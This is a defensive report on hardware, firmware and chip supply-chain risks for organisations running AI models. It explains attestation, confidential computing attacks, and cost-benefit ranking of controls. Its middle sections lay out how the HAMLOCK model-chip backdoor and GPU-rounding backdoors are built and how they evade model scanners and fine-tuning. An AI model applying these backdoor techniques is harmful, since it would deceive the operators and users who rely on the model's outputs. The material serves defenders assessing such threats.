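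Patching costs more because it can take machines out of service. Axios' *Generative AI puts GPU security in the spotlight* (2024) quoted a security executive who said that customers pay so much for GPUs that they can't afford to have them offline for updates. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each and rents out each GPU for $3 an hour. If the update takes each server offline for an hour, the data centre loses $24,000 in rent. That is a modest price for fixing a vulnerability like CVE-2024-54085, though interrupting a large training run could cost much more.

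Owners can cut the cost of patching by starting with the flaws that attackers can exploit with the least access. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a BMC flaw, found by researchers at the GPU cloud company CoreWeave, that an attacker can use only with administrator rights. Patching it can usually wait for planned maintenance, but a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login needs a patch sooner. After a suspected intrusion, the owner has to rewrite the BMC's storage from outside or replace the board, because an implant may fake the upgrade, as iLOBleed did.

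### Signature checks and inspection

Secure boot makes each piece of code check the signature on the next before running it. It should begin with code or a key that an attacker can't change, typically stored in the chip. Many servers already support it, so most of the work is choosing suitable hardware, turning secure boot on and keeping it working through updates.

A server with secure boot enabled can still run altered UEFI code, because the check may begin after that code has started. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) replaced part of the UEFI code on an AMD server board, and the board started normally. An owner should therefore ask which code the first check covers, and ask the supplier to show that the machine rejects an altered UEFI image.

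Signature checks can also contain mistakes, as the BlueField-3 bypass shows. Google found another weakness in how AMD processors checked microcode (instructions built into the processor that its maker can update). According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, the finding dates to February 2025 and the weakness let malicious microcode load. If an attacker gets into the manufacturer's build system, the malicious firmware may carry a genuine signature, as the October release of LiteLLM did.

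When a server is delivered, its owner can check for altered firmware by comparing the installed firmware with known good copies before the server goes into use. Eclypsium offers this as a service and says its database covers more than 15 million firmware images (*Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Ideally the inspector reads the firmware directly from the storage chip, because a tampered controller can return the version number of unaltered firmware. This takes time and skill, so an owner may inspect only a sample of servers.

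Inspecting a small sample of servers can reveal widespread tampering but will probably miss a single altered machine. If an attacker intercepted one server in a delivery of 100 and added an implant, a random sample of 10 has only a 10% chance of including it. If 20 servers contain the implant, the chance of including at least one is about 90%. The chance of detection is lower if the inspector might not recognise an implant. Buyers that a state is likely to target may need to inspect every server, but most others can reasonably check a few. Cloud providers should repeat the check whenever a bare-metal server changes customers.

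### One attestation exchange, step by step

The insurer cannot inspect the server it rents because it has no physical access to it, but it can use attestation if the provider offers it. Suppose the insurer rents a virtual machine on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU and has encrypted its fine-tuned weights. It wants to release the decryption key only to a machine it trusts.

1. The insurer's own computer, the verifier, sends the virtual machine a new random number. This prevents anyone from answering with an old statement.
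2. The processor has already recorded hashes of the virtual machine's initial software. It returns these with the random number in a signed statement, called a quote. The certificate for the signing key leads back to Intel.
3. The GPU returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. Its certificate leads back to NVIDIA.
4. The verifier checks the signatures and the random number, and confirms that the manufacturers haven't revoked the keys.
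5. The verifier compares the hashes with reference measurements, the values that a clean machine should give. The insurer calculates these for its own software and gets those for the GPU from NVIDIA.
6. If everything matches, the verifier sends the decryption key. Otherwise the weights stay encrypted.

As a similar safeguard, the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the attestation chain validates, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

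Keeping the reference measurements current takes most of the work. Every update to the software or the GPU's firmware changes the hashes, and an out-of-date list would lock the insurer out of its own system. The approved software also has to be safe, because a machine running an approved image will pass attestation even if that image contains a malicious version of LiteLLM.

The exchange covers the state of the software when the virtual machine started, so it won't reveal a later intrusion. It also doesn't cover the server's BMC or DPU, so the data centre's owner would need separate signed statements from those devices, if they support them.

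### Confidential computing and the attacks on it

Confidential computing is meant to make a virtual machine's security depend less on the server's other firmware. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared server, doesn't have. A DPU that read this memory should get only encrypted data, so Eclypsium's attack should fail.

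NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs, but how much it covers depends on the model. The H100 encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs are left unprotected. The Blackwell generation protects both. Confidential computing needs suitable processors and GPUs, and the encrypted transfers slow some work down, so it is the most expensive defence discussed here for an owner who has to buy new machines. A renter may only have to choose a different product, if its provider offers one.

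Researchers have broken these protections several times since 2025.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM and WireTap (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | Undermine the processor's protections |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access to a server with newer DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system kernel | Steal attestation keys and pass attestation without any protection |
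| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and UEFI on an AMD server | Read and change protected memory, and forge attestation |
| BREAKFAST (2026) | Control of the hypervisor on an AMD server | Make AMD's security processor write values that the attacker chose |

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a memory module and its slot. The processor always encrypts the same data in the same memory location to the same result, so an attacker who watches the traffic can recognise repeated values and eventually work out a secret key. The team built their equipment for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, and could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running work with no protection.

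Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change this encryption on current processors. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope, so customers have to trust whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some users now check that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only named processors. For the insurer, a large cloud provider's locked building is probably a better defence against TEE.fail than anything it could add itself.

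Fabricked is more worrying for a cloud customer because it needs no physical access. AMD's security processor writes a table that controls what can access each part of memory. Schlüter and colleagues used malicious UEFI code to divert these writes, leaving a faulty table that no longer kept the hypervisor out of the customer's memory. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. AMD has since issued patches, according to The New Indian Express, so a customer should check that the provider has installed them. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses a related technique that starts from the hypervisor.

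A dishonest provider already controls the hypervisor and the UEFI code. An outsider might be able to get the same control through an exposed BMC, which can update the server's firmware and choose what the server boots from. This could give the outsider the access that Fabricked requires on an unpatched server. Confidential computing is a useful extra barrier, but a provider that offers it still has to isolate its management network and patch its BMCs.

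### Why server owners should start here before chips

A data centre's owner should generally secure firmware and management controllers before worrying about altered chips. Attackers can reach a badly configured BMC remotely, whereas a hardware Trojan requires access to a chip's design or manufacture. CISA has also listed a BMC flaw as exploited in real attacks. Isolating BMCs on the network may take days and patches are usually free, but the owner has no cheap way to look inside a finished GPU.

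An attacker doesn't need a state's resources to break into a reachable, unpatched BMC. RAND gives a lone professional hacker (OC2) a 60 to 80% chance of success with flaws that already have a patch, though that score covers software in general and is only a rough guide to BMCs. Changing a model's weights without anyone noticing is harder. Eclypsium names state actors as capable of it, and there seems to be no public case of anyone doing it outside research. A BMC intrusion is more likely to lead to what criminals already do, such as wiping disks or demanding a ransom.

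The argument is strongest for isolation and patching. An owner would need to justify inspecting every server or moving everything to confidential computing by the value of its data and models. An owner who expects a state to attack may have to pay for those measures and consider the security of its chips at the same time.

The insurer can't isolate or patch its provider's BMCs, but it can ask whether customers' machines can reach the BMCs, how quickly the provider installs urgent firmware patches and what it checks before reassigning a server to another customer. The insurer can also rent a virtual machine instead of a bare-metal server, which reduces the danger from a previous customer, and choose one with attestation if the fine-tuned weights or customer data justify the extra work. A customer of a model API can only ask the company that runs the model the same questions.

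## Attacks in chips and boards, and what can be done about them

A cloud provider that isolates its BMCs and keeps its firmware up to date could still be running the insurer's model on altered circuits. An attacker can add a component to a board, such as a small chip that intercepts signals between two others, or can change the silicon inside a chip. Someone who opens the machine and knows what should be there may spot an added component, but altered silicon has the same package and markings as a genuine chip. Criminals added components to cryptocurrency wallets in 2026, while most knowledge of altered AI chips comes from research.

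### Where someone can alter a circuit

A chip's designer writes a description of the circuit and licenses ready-made blocks from other firms to save time. Software tools turn the description into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. The foundry uses the layout to make masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit onto wafers. Other companies then package the chips, mount them on boards and ship them.

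| Point | Who has access | What they could change | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed design blocks | The block's supplier | The circuit inside the block | Buyers of every chip that includes the block |
| Design tools | The tool's maker, or an intruder on the designer's computers | The layout that the tool generates | Buyers of every chip with that layout |
| Foundry | Engineers who handle layout files or masks, or someone who intercepts the files | Parts of the layout | Buyers of every chip from the altered masks |
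| Packaging and board assembly | Factory staff and their suppliers | Extra or substituted components | Buyers of a batch of boards |
| Shipping and resale | Couriers, warehouses, resellers, intelligence agencies | Extra or substituted components | Chosen buyers, or one reseller's customers |

An attack at the foundry needs only one person with access to the chip's design files. As Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, that person could swap a few standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up most of a digital chip. If the replacements come from the foundry's own library, the normal production process will carry the change through. Someone could also make the swap remotely by tampering with the files on their way to the foundry.

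To alter a chip, an attacker needs knowledge of the design as well as access. A foundry engineer would have to work out which few of a huge number of cells matter. The designer's own staff know what each part does, but colleagues review their work. A courier can't alter silicon but could open a box and add a part, which takes much less skill, so an attacker late in the supply chain will usually prefer to add a component.

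### Why testing can miss a Trojan

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger that activates a payload when some rare condition occurs. The condition might be a particular number, a sequence of inputs or the millionth calculation. The payload might change a result, leak a key or stop the chip.

Manufacturers test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. A Trojan leaves the outputs correct until its trigger occurs, so the chip passes unless a test input happens to set the Trojan off. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing a billion per second would take about 585 years to cover them all. A trigger that needs several numbers in the right order is even harder to hit by chance.

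Testers can also measure a chip's power use or timing to look for a Trojan, because even a dormant trigger circuit draws some current. But Trojan-free chips from the same wafer also differ slightly, and that variation hides a small enough Trojan. Dorschel and colleagues recommend these tests because they are cheap and leave the chip intact, but only alongside physical inspection.

### HAMLOCK, a backdoor split between model and chip

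A Trojan would need a lot of circuitry to recognise a particular kind of image by itself. The attack in *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the model to recognise the image. It alters one to three of the model's neurons, units that each compute a single number from their inputs, so that these numbers become unusually high when an image contains a small square patch. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly. A trigger circuit in the chip monitors the altered neurons, and when their values are high enough, a payload circuit raises the score of the class the attacker wants.

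In the one-neuron version, the attacker picks a neuron in the model's first layer, which works directly on the pixels, and sets its weights to zero everywhere except where the patch will be. Nothing else in the picture can then affect that neuron. After some adjustment, only the patch pushes the neuron's value above zero, so the trigger circuit needs to check only one bit, the value's sign.

Another version alters one neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers, because a defender might inspect the first layer closely. Its circuit reads the eight bits that give the rough size of each neuron's value and activates only if all three values exceed their thresholds. The attacker needs about 100 sample images to set this up, although five were enough for a 70% success rate in one test.

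Amgain and colleagues tested the attack on four standard image datasets. The table gives the share of images with the patch that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class. Where there are two figures, the first is for the VGG-16 model and the second for ResNet-18. The test on handwritten digits used a smaller model, LeNet.

| Images | Without the malicious chip | With it, one neuron | With it, three neurons |
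|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.0%, 0.2% | 100%, 100% | 96.8%, 97.0% |
| Small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.5%, 0.6% | 100%, 100% | 93.6%, 96.0% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 0.1%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 93.0%, 97.0% |

The alterations only slightly reduced the models' accuracy on ordinary images. A buyer might notice the largest drop, 2.8 percentage points on ImageNet, if the original model's score were available for comparison.

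Model scanners can find little evidence of this backdoor. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small patch that changes the model's answer, but this backdoor's patch has no effect without the malicious chip. Neural Cleanse and a second scanner, MNTD, flagged none of the altered models. They also missed every model with DFBA, an older backdoor that works on any hardware, so this result is weak evidence that splitting the backdoor between the model and the chip is what hid it.

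The results for IBD-PSC and TED are better evidence. These two detectors try to identify individual images that contain a trigger, and Amgain and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.89 or higher against DFBA, but between 0.47 and 0.51 against HAMLOCK's models without the malicious chip. Amgain and colleagues also tested two other detectors, STRIP and BBCal, on the complete system with the malicious chip. Neither scored above 0.60, though they did little better against DFBA.

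Fine-tuning the model or pruning it (removing neurons that seem unnecessary) didn't help much either. The one-neuron version still worked every time after each of the four methods tested, although Amgain and colleagues had to adjust the attack slightly to survive pruning. The three-neuron version succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. Fine-tuning corrects a model's mistakes, and this model makes none on images with the patch, so there is no error that would cause training to change the altered neurons.

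The added circuit took up 71 to 100 square micrometres, at most 0.10% of the chip's area. It raised power use by 0.05% or less on the LeNet and ResNet-18 chips. On the VGG-16 chip, a small, heavily optimised design, the increase was 1.14% for one neuron and 3.39% for three. Amgain and colleagues call the Trojan undetectable, arguing that manufacturing variation would hide it, but a 3.39% rise in power might well be measurable. They estimated the area and power with design software, using a 45-nanometre process, and didn't make or test any physical chips.

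HAMLOCK is also hard to carry out, because the attacker has to control both the model and the chip. A dishonest firm that builds customers' models into custom chips could do this alone, by altering both the neurons and the circuit. Otherwise, the victim has to download a model that the attacker has altered and then take it to a manufacturer that works with the same attacker.

The study covers custom chips for small devices, such as sensors and vehicles, but not GPUs. On a chip that runs many different models, the attacker would also have to ensure that the altered part of the circuit processes the altered neurons. Amgain and colleagues assume that a vendor in control of the chip's software could arrange this. They tested only image classifiers, where the attacker can fix the position of the trigger patch. A trigger phrase can appear anywhere in a policyholder's question, so a language model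 might not give the circuit as clear a signal. The insurer runs a language model on general-purpose GPUs, and nobody seems to have shown that HAMLOCK would work there.

### An altered model on honest chips

An attacker can exploit hardware without tampering with any chip. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built models that give one answer on one type of ordinary NVIDIA GPU and a different answer on another.

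The attack relies on rounding. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and different GPUs add in different orders. Möller and colleagues give a calculation whose exact answer is 1, for which an NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Such differences almost never change a model's decision.

The attacker first chooses an input, such as a photograph, and adjusts the model until its two highest-scoring classes for that input are almost tied. The attacker then makes many slightly different copies of the model, by reordering some of its weights or flipping five bits in them, and keeps one in which rounding breaks the tie differently on the two GPUs. The whole procedure repeats up to six times.

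Möller and colleagues tried this on three image models and five GPU set-ups from three generations of NVIDIA hardware, with 100 photographs for each pair. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average, except where two set-ups computed identical results, leaving no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. The researchers could also make a model err on one type of GPU and stay correct on all the others, with success rates between 64% and 99%.

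A company that examined a suspicious answer on its development machines could therefore see the correct result, while its production machines kept giving the wrong one. But each backdoor affects only inputs that the attacker chose in advance. The attack still worked more than half the time with four photographs in one model, but it became ineffective with more. The attacker also has to know which GPUs the victim uses.

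Fine-tuning removes most of these backdoors, unlike HAMLOCK's. A single training step on clean data left about 6% of them working in one model and less than 0.4% in the other two, probably because almost any change to the weights disturbs such a fine balance. If the result carries over from images to text, the insurer's own fine-tuning would protect it, as long as the attacker couldn't tamper with the model afterwards. Running the model at lower numerical precision left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working.

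Separate checks of the model and the chip can miss both attacks. HAMLOCK's model gives correct answers when scanned on its own, and its chip does correct arithmetic when tested with any other model. In the attack by Möller and colleagues, every chip is genuine and the model may behave perfectly on the machine used for testing. A company should therefore test the finished model on the same type of GPU that will serve its customers, and repeat the tests on a different type. The tests will miss an attack unless they include the attacker's patch or photograph, so a clean result is only modest reassurance.

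### Implants in cryptocurrency wallets

The best-documented recent hardware attack was on cryptocurrency wallets, not AI systems. On 9 October 2026, customers in Southeast Asia began reporting thefts from their Ledger hardware wallets, small devices that keep the secret keys to cryptocurrency off the owner's computer. Ledger traced all the confirmed cases to one reseller, CryptoBilis. Blockchain researchers put the losses at more than $93 million, according to Help Net Security's *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft* (2026), though Ledger hasn't verified the totals.

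The Block's *Ledger confirms hardware implant in CryptoBilis reseller units as MediaMarkt suspends sales* (2026) reports that someone had put an extra circuit board inside Ledger wallets sold by CryptoBilis. The board captured the 24-word recovery phrase during set-up and sent it out over the mobile network. Ledger says the implant didn't modify the wallet's secure chip or operating system. Mark Karpelès, the former head of the Mt. Gox exchange, bought a tampered Ledger in Malaysia and says it arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's authenticity check. The check tests the secure chip, which was genuine. Attestation on a server would also miss a component that only listens.

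Trezor, a competing manufacturer, had also sold through CryptoBilis. A customer in Indonesia found a similar board behind the screen of his Trezor Safe 5. Clubic's *Des circuits espions découverts dans des portefeuilles crypto Trezor* reports that Trezor confirmed implants in three devices, one after a laboratory examination and two from owners' photographs. Nobody has reported a theft from a tampered Trezor.

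A particular sequence of commands sent to the screen triggered the Trezor implant. On 11 November Trezor released an update that changed the order of those commands, and the company told Protos that this made the implants useless (*Trezor cuts reseller network by 80% after finding more spy implants*). The update couldn't remove the board or recover a phrase that the attackers already had, and the attackers could presumably design the next implant to recognise the new order.

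These cases weaken the assumption that only states tamper with hardware. Protos reports that Ledger's investigation found an organised crime group that had spent millions on the operation, including on servers to collect the phrases and a system for laundering the money. That exceeds the $1 million RAND allows for OC3 but falls within the budget for OC4, and the group presumably lacked a state's legal cover. It may also have had a long time to prepare. In *Reverse Engineering a Ledger Nano X Hardware Implant*, Grand (2026) traces an implant in another Ledger model to a Reddit post from August 2025, although it isn't clear that the same people made it.

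The attackers left the wallets' secure chips alone and recorded what appeared on the screens. Someone who wanted data from an AI server might also find it cheaper to add a component beside an unmodified GPU than to alter the GPU. But the wallets were unusually attractive targets, since each might hold a fortune and anyone with the recovery phrase could take it at once. A thief who altered a server would still have to get something valuable out of it and find a way to sell it.

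### Interception, Supermicro and altered silicon

States have opened equipment in transit. Glenn Greenwald's book *No Place to Hide* (2014) reproduces a 2010 US National Security Agency document describing how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed "beacon implants", repacked the boxes and sent them on. Such an implant may be altered firmware or an added part, so the document is stronger evidence of access during shipping than of tampering with circuits. The agency chose specific targets, so an ordinary company is unlikely to be one of them.

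The evidence for the best-known claim about servers is much weaker. In *The Big Hack* (2018), *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had put tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards and reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. An outside investigation that Supermicro commissioned found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg made further claims in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

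Neither article came with an altered board that independent experts could examine. The story could still be true, since companies and intelligence services have reasons to keep such a discovery quiet. The attack Bloomberg described is technically possible, and the wallets contained something broadly similar. But an attack on so many companies should have left physical evidence somewhere, so defenders shouldn't count it as a confirmed case.

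Even if it were true, it would concern an added component. Amgain and colleagues cite two examples of backdoors in silicon, but neither shows someone secretly altering a chip during manufacture. One is a hidden means of access in a military-grade programmable chip, whose maker denied designing such a feature. In the other, researchers defeated Cisco's secure boot by altering a programmable chip's configuration data. Amgain and colleagues offer no confirmed case of altered silicon in AI accelerators and acknowledge that such incidents have not been widely observed. Well-made Trojans would be hard to find, so a lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety here than for malicious packages.

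### Defences and who can use them

| Defence | Who can use it | Main cost | Added components | Altered silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sourcing | Any buyer | Higher prices, fewer sellers | Makes them less likely | Helps only against counterfeit or substituted chips |
| Delivery inspection | Whoever receives the machine | Skilled staff, reference boards | Finds many of them | Doesn't find it |
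| Imaging against the design | The chip's designer | Microscopes, experts, destroyed chips | Doesn't find them | Finds many changes made after the design was final |
| Formal verification | The chip's designer | Months of specialist work | Doesn't find them | Finds some changes made before the design was final |
| Repeating computations elsewhere | Anyone who can run the model on other hardware | Grows with the share of work repeated | Finds those that change answers | Finds changes that affect answers |

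Trusted sourcing means buying from the manufacturer, or from a seller that the manufacturer supervises closely, and recording who held the equipment on the way. Ledger and Trezor had both authorised the reseller CryptoBilis, but authorisation alone didn't protect its customers. Ledger has since reminded resellers never to restock returned products. Trezor has set rules on how resellers source and store devices and who can handle them, and has cut its reseller network by about 80%.

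For a buyer of GPUs, the main risk is probably the second-hand or grey market, where nobody can say who has opened a machine. Avoiding that market costs money when GPUs are scarce, and it doesn't protect against tampering at the foundry, since official and grey-market sellers get their chips from the same one. The US Defense Department accredits trusted chip suppliers for its own needs, but an ordinary buyer can't have NVIDIA's latest GPU made by one of them.

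Delivery inspection means comparing a new machine with photographs or X-rays of a known good one. It works best on boards, where an extra part takes up visible space. Trezor advises owners not to weigh or open their wallets to look for an implant. The Indonesian customer did notice a difference in weight, but Help Net Security's *Trezor warns some of its wallets may hide a seed-stealing implant* (2026) adds that small differences can have other causes. A data centre's technicians are better placed than a wallet's owner because they can ask the manufacturer for a reference board and open the server without ruining it. They may still miss a part that resembles an ordinary component or sits under a heat sink. As with firmware, checking only a sample of machines will probably miss a single altered server.

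### Comparing a chip with its design

A chip's designer can take a finished chip apart, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare every standard cell with the layout. A team from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Ruhr University Bochum tried this in 2023 on four generations of chips. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so they altered the design files and looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

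*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's press release for the study, reports that the researchers found 37 of 40 changes to the chips. The three they missed were all in the newest generation of chips. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images with a new method and reported results for 24 of the changes, each of which swapped one standard cell for another.

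| Generation | Swaps found, 2023 method | False alarms, 2023 method | Swaps found, 2026 method | False alarms, 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 method raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. The detection rates are much less certain, because detecting three out of six is compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 88%.

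At 28 nm, a single speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells. Dorschel and colleagues also found that some cells with different functions look the same, a problem that better microscopes alone would not solve. A buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter reverses it, yet in the 28 nm images some pairs of them had identical patterns of vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The researchers found five look-alike pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm, though some pairs there came close.

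The 2023 team chose its swaps more or less at random, but an informed attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two cells in a 28 nm version of a small open-source processor's design and three in a 65 nm version. In both versions, the circuit that controls whether a program may perform a restricted operation then always allowed it. They simulated the altered processors but didn't manufacture them. This Trojan has no trigger, so a test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that stayed dormant until triggered would need many more swaps.

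Their remedy, leaving nine types of cell out of the 28 nm design, removed all five identical pairs and increased area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. They also recommend that, before paying for any microscopy, designers secure the design files by signing what goes to the foundry, strictly controlling access and logging every change.

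Imaging destroys the chip, so it can only provide evidence about others like it. If the concern is altered masks at the foundry, one sample could reveal the change, because the masks print it into every chip. Someone who substitutes a few chips during packaging will probably go undetected. Current AI chips are made with much finer processes than 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Imaging also compares the chip with the designer's own files, so it would miss a Trojan in a licensed block, which would be in both.

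Formal verification can cover part of that gap. It uses mathematics to prove that a design has a stated property for every possible input, including rare inputs that might trigger an attack. A designer might prove that a multiplier always multiplies correctly, or that the layout produced by a design tool behaves the same as the original description. The proof covers only the property that someone thought to state, so a correct multiplier could still be next to a circuit that leaks keys. Large circuits are also very hard to verify as a whole, so designers focus on the most important blocks. Formal verification of the design also can't detect a change that the foundry makes later.

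### Repeating the work on another vendor's chips

Running the same model on two vendors' hardware and comparing the answers can reveal a Trojan without any knowledge of the circuits. A Trojan for one company's GPU won't work in a different design, so an attacker would have to compromise both. The method would catch HAMLOCK whenever an image with the trigger was among those run on both, because the uncompromised chip would classify it correctly. It wouldn't catch a backdoor entirely in the weights, since both chips would give the same wrong answer, or a Trojan that steals data without changing the answers.

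Repeating every answer roughly doubles the computing bill, and repeating only a sample may miss a rare attack. If a company repeats a random 1% of its answers, it has a 1% chance of catching a single triggered answer and about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100, but a fraudster may need only one. The insurer could instead repeat every answer that commits it to a payment and skip general questions about opening hours.

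Even chips that haven't been tampered with can produce different answers from the same language model, because rounding sometimes changes a word, and one changed word early in an answer can change everything after it. It is probably better to have the second machine calculate the probability of each word in the first machine's finished answer than to compare two separately generated answers. A word to which the second machine gives a very low probability deserves attention. This also takes less computation than generating the answer again, because a machine can process all the words of a finished text together.

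A comparison that allows for rounding differences will also miss the backdoors of Möller and colleagues, which work through differences of about that size. The insurer should therefore also compare final decisions, such as whether a claim is covered, and send any disagreement to a person. Disagreements would often come from near-ties rather than a backdoor, but a person should review any decision about money that depends on rounding anyway.

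Chips from two vendors can share a supply chain. NVIDIA and AMD both rely on TSMC, so a dishonest employee there might be able to get access to both companies' chips. But that person would have to understand two unrelated designs and alter them to produce the same wrong answer, which is far harder than altering one. Using chips from different foundries would be better still, but few companies can make the most advanced chips.

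### What a buyer can change

Most buyers can control only where their hardware comes from and how many kinds they use. They can't check a GPU for tampering by imaging it unless they have the layout to compare it with, and NVIDIA has no reason to give customers its most valuable designs. Without those designs, buyers can't formally verify the chip either. They also can't choose NVIDIA's design tools or licensed blocks, and a single customer has little influence over who handles files at TSMC. Companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google and Amazon, can do much more, though they too depend on outside foundries.

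The owner of a data centre can buy directly from the manufacturer, set terms for storage and transport, and inspect what arrives. The owner could also buy from a second vendor, but would then have to maintain two sets of software and train staff on both. That expense looks reasonable only if the second vendor has other advantages, such as price or availability.

The insurer can ask its provider whether the servers came directly from the manufacturer and whether anyone checks them on arrival. Because its model is open-weight, it can also rent another vendor's chips for a few hours and rerun its tests and most expensive decisions there, which an API customer can't do. The rental would cost little, though getting the model to run on unfamiliar hardware would take some effort.

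## Comparing software and hardware risks on one scale

A company with a limited budget has to choose between defences such as rerunning answers on a second vendor's chips, pinning packages and isolating BMCs. This means comparing attacks that may differ a thousandfold in how often they happen. Two methods put these attacks on one scale, and the right one depends on the attacker.

A company can rank its defences against opportunistic attackers, who take whatever victims they can get, by the expected loss avoided per dollar spent. Expected loss is the yearly probability that an attack succeeds multiplied by the damage it would do. A determined attacker wants something from one company in particular and will choose the cheapest way to get it, so the company should find that attack vector and make it more expensive.

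The methods differ because opportunists mostly don't react to one company's defences. The thieves had no reason to attack the firmware of a LiteLLM user who had pinned an old version, because plenty of other users had installed the malware. A determined attacker might well have tried the firmware next.

### Expected loss avoided per dollar

All the figures in this table are invented, as is the company they describe.

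| Risk | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected loss | Cost of control | Risk removed | Loss avoided | Avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | $60,000 | 70% | $140,000 | $2.33 |
| Models | 1% | $3 million | $30,000 | $20,000 | 50% | $15,000 | $0.75 |
| Firmware | 1% | $5 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | 80% | $40,000 | $1.60 |
| Chips | 0.01% | $20 million | $2,000 | $300,000 | 50% | $1,000 | $0.003 |

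With a budget of $85,000, the company should buy the package and firmware controls, which together avoid $180,000 of expected loss a year. It shouldn't buy the model control even with another $20,000, because that control avoids only $15,000 a year. Chip tampering would do ten times as much damage as a bad package, but it is a thousand times less likely.

A control breaks even when the expected loss it avoids equals its cost. The break-even probability of an attack is therefore the control's cost divided by the product of the damage and the share of risk removed. For chip inspection that is $300,000 / ($20 million × 0.5), or 3% a year, which is 300 times the assumed probability. Even if an attack were 100 times more likely than assumed, inspection would still cost more than the expected loss it avoids.

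Buying controls in the order they are listed can be a poor choice when they are expensive and can't be bought in part. With $50,000, the company couldn't afford the package control at the top of the list and should buy the firmware control instead. Controls can also overlap. A limit on outgoing traffic protects against both malicious packages and model files that carry code, so a company that has bought it should recalculate the remaining risks before buying anything else.

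The probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. RAND's feasibility scores aren't enough on their own, because they describe the most capable attacker in each grade and don't include how many operations a company faces in a year. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (Redondo, Ríos Insua and colleagues, 2019) fills gaps in the data with structured expert judgement, a formal way of collecting and combining experts' estimates. Its method covers attacks on an organisation and on its suppliers, and can rank the suppliers.

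Researchers may be able to get better data on software risks. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (2022) found that the structure of a company's supply chain helps predict its future data breaches. But a model trained on data breaches cannot estimate how often someone alters a chip.

### The cheapest path

When British banks began to require PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in payments without the card present rose sharply. Böhme and Moore (2010) call this pattern an iterated weakest link. Attackers exploit the easiest weakness, defenders fix it, and attackers move on to the next. Against such an attacker, a control that stops 70% of malicious packages removes less than 70% of a company's risk, because the attacker can switch to another route.

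Suppose a determined attacker can reach the same goal through software, firmware or a chip. The attacker's costs below are all invented.

| Situation | Software | Firmware | Chip | Cheapest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 million | $5 million | $100 million | Software, $1 million |
| After doubling the cost of a chip attack | $1 million | $5 million | $200 million | Software, $1 million |
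| After hardening software only | $20 million | $5 million | $100 million | Firmware, $5 million |
| After hardening software and firmware | $20 million | $30 million | $100 million | Software, $20 million |
| The same, against a state with a chip implant ready | $20 million | $30 million | $10 million | Chip, $10 million |

Chip defences are worthless at the start, however cheap they are, because this attacker would never use the chip. Hardening software alone makes a software attack 20 times as expensive, but the attacker can switch to firmware for $5 million. The cheapest path costs $20 million only after the company has hardened both software and firmware.

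The order changes in the last row because the state has already developed its implant and can use it for $10 million. Further spending on software or firmware does nothing against this state until the chip route costs more than $20 million. In RAND's grades, the largest budget for an OC4 operation is $10 million, which is just enough to use the implant but only half of the $20 million.

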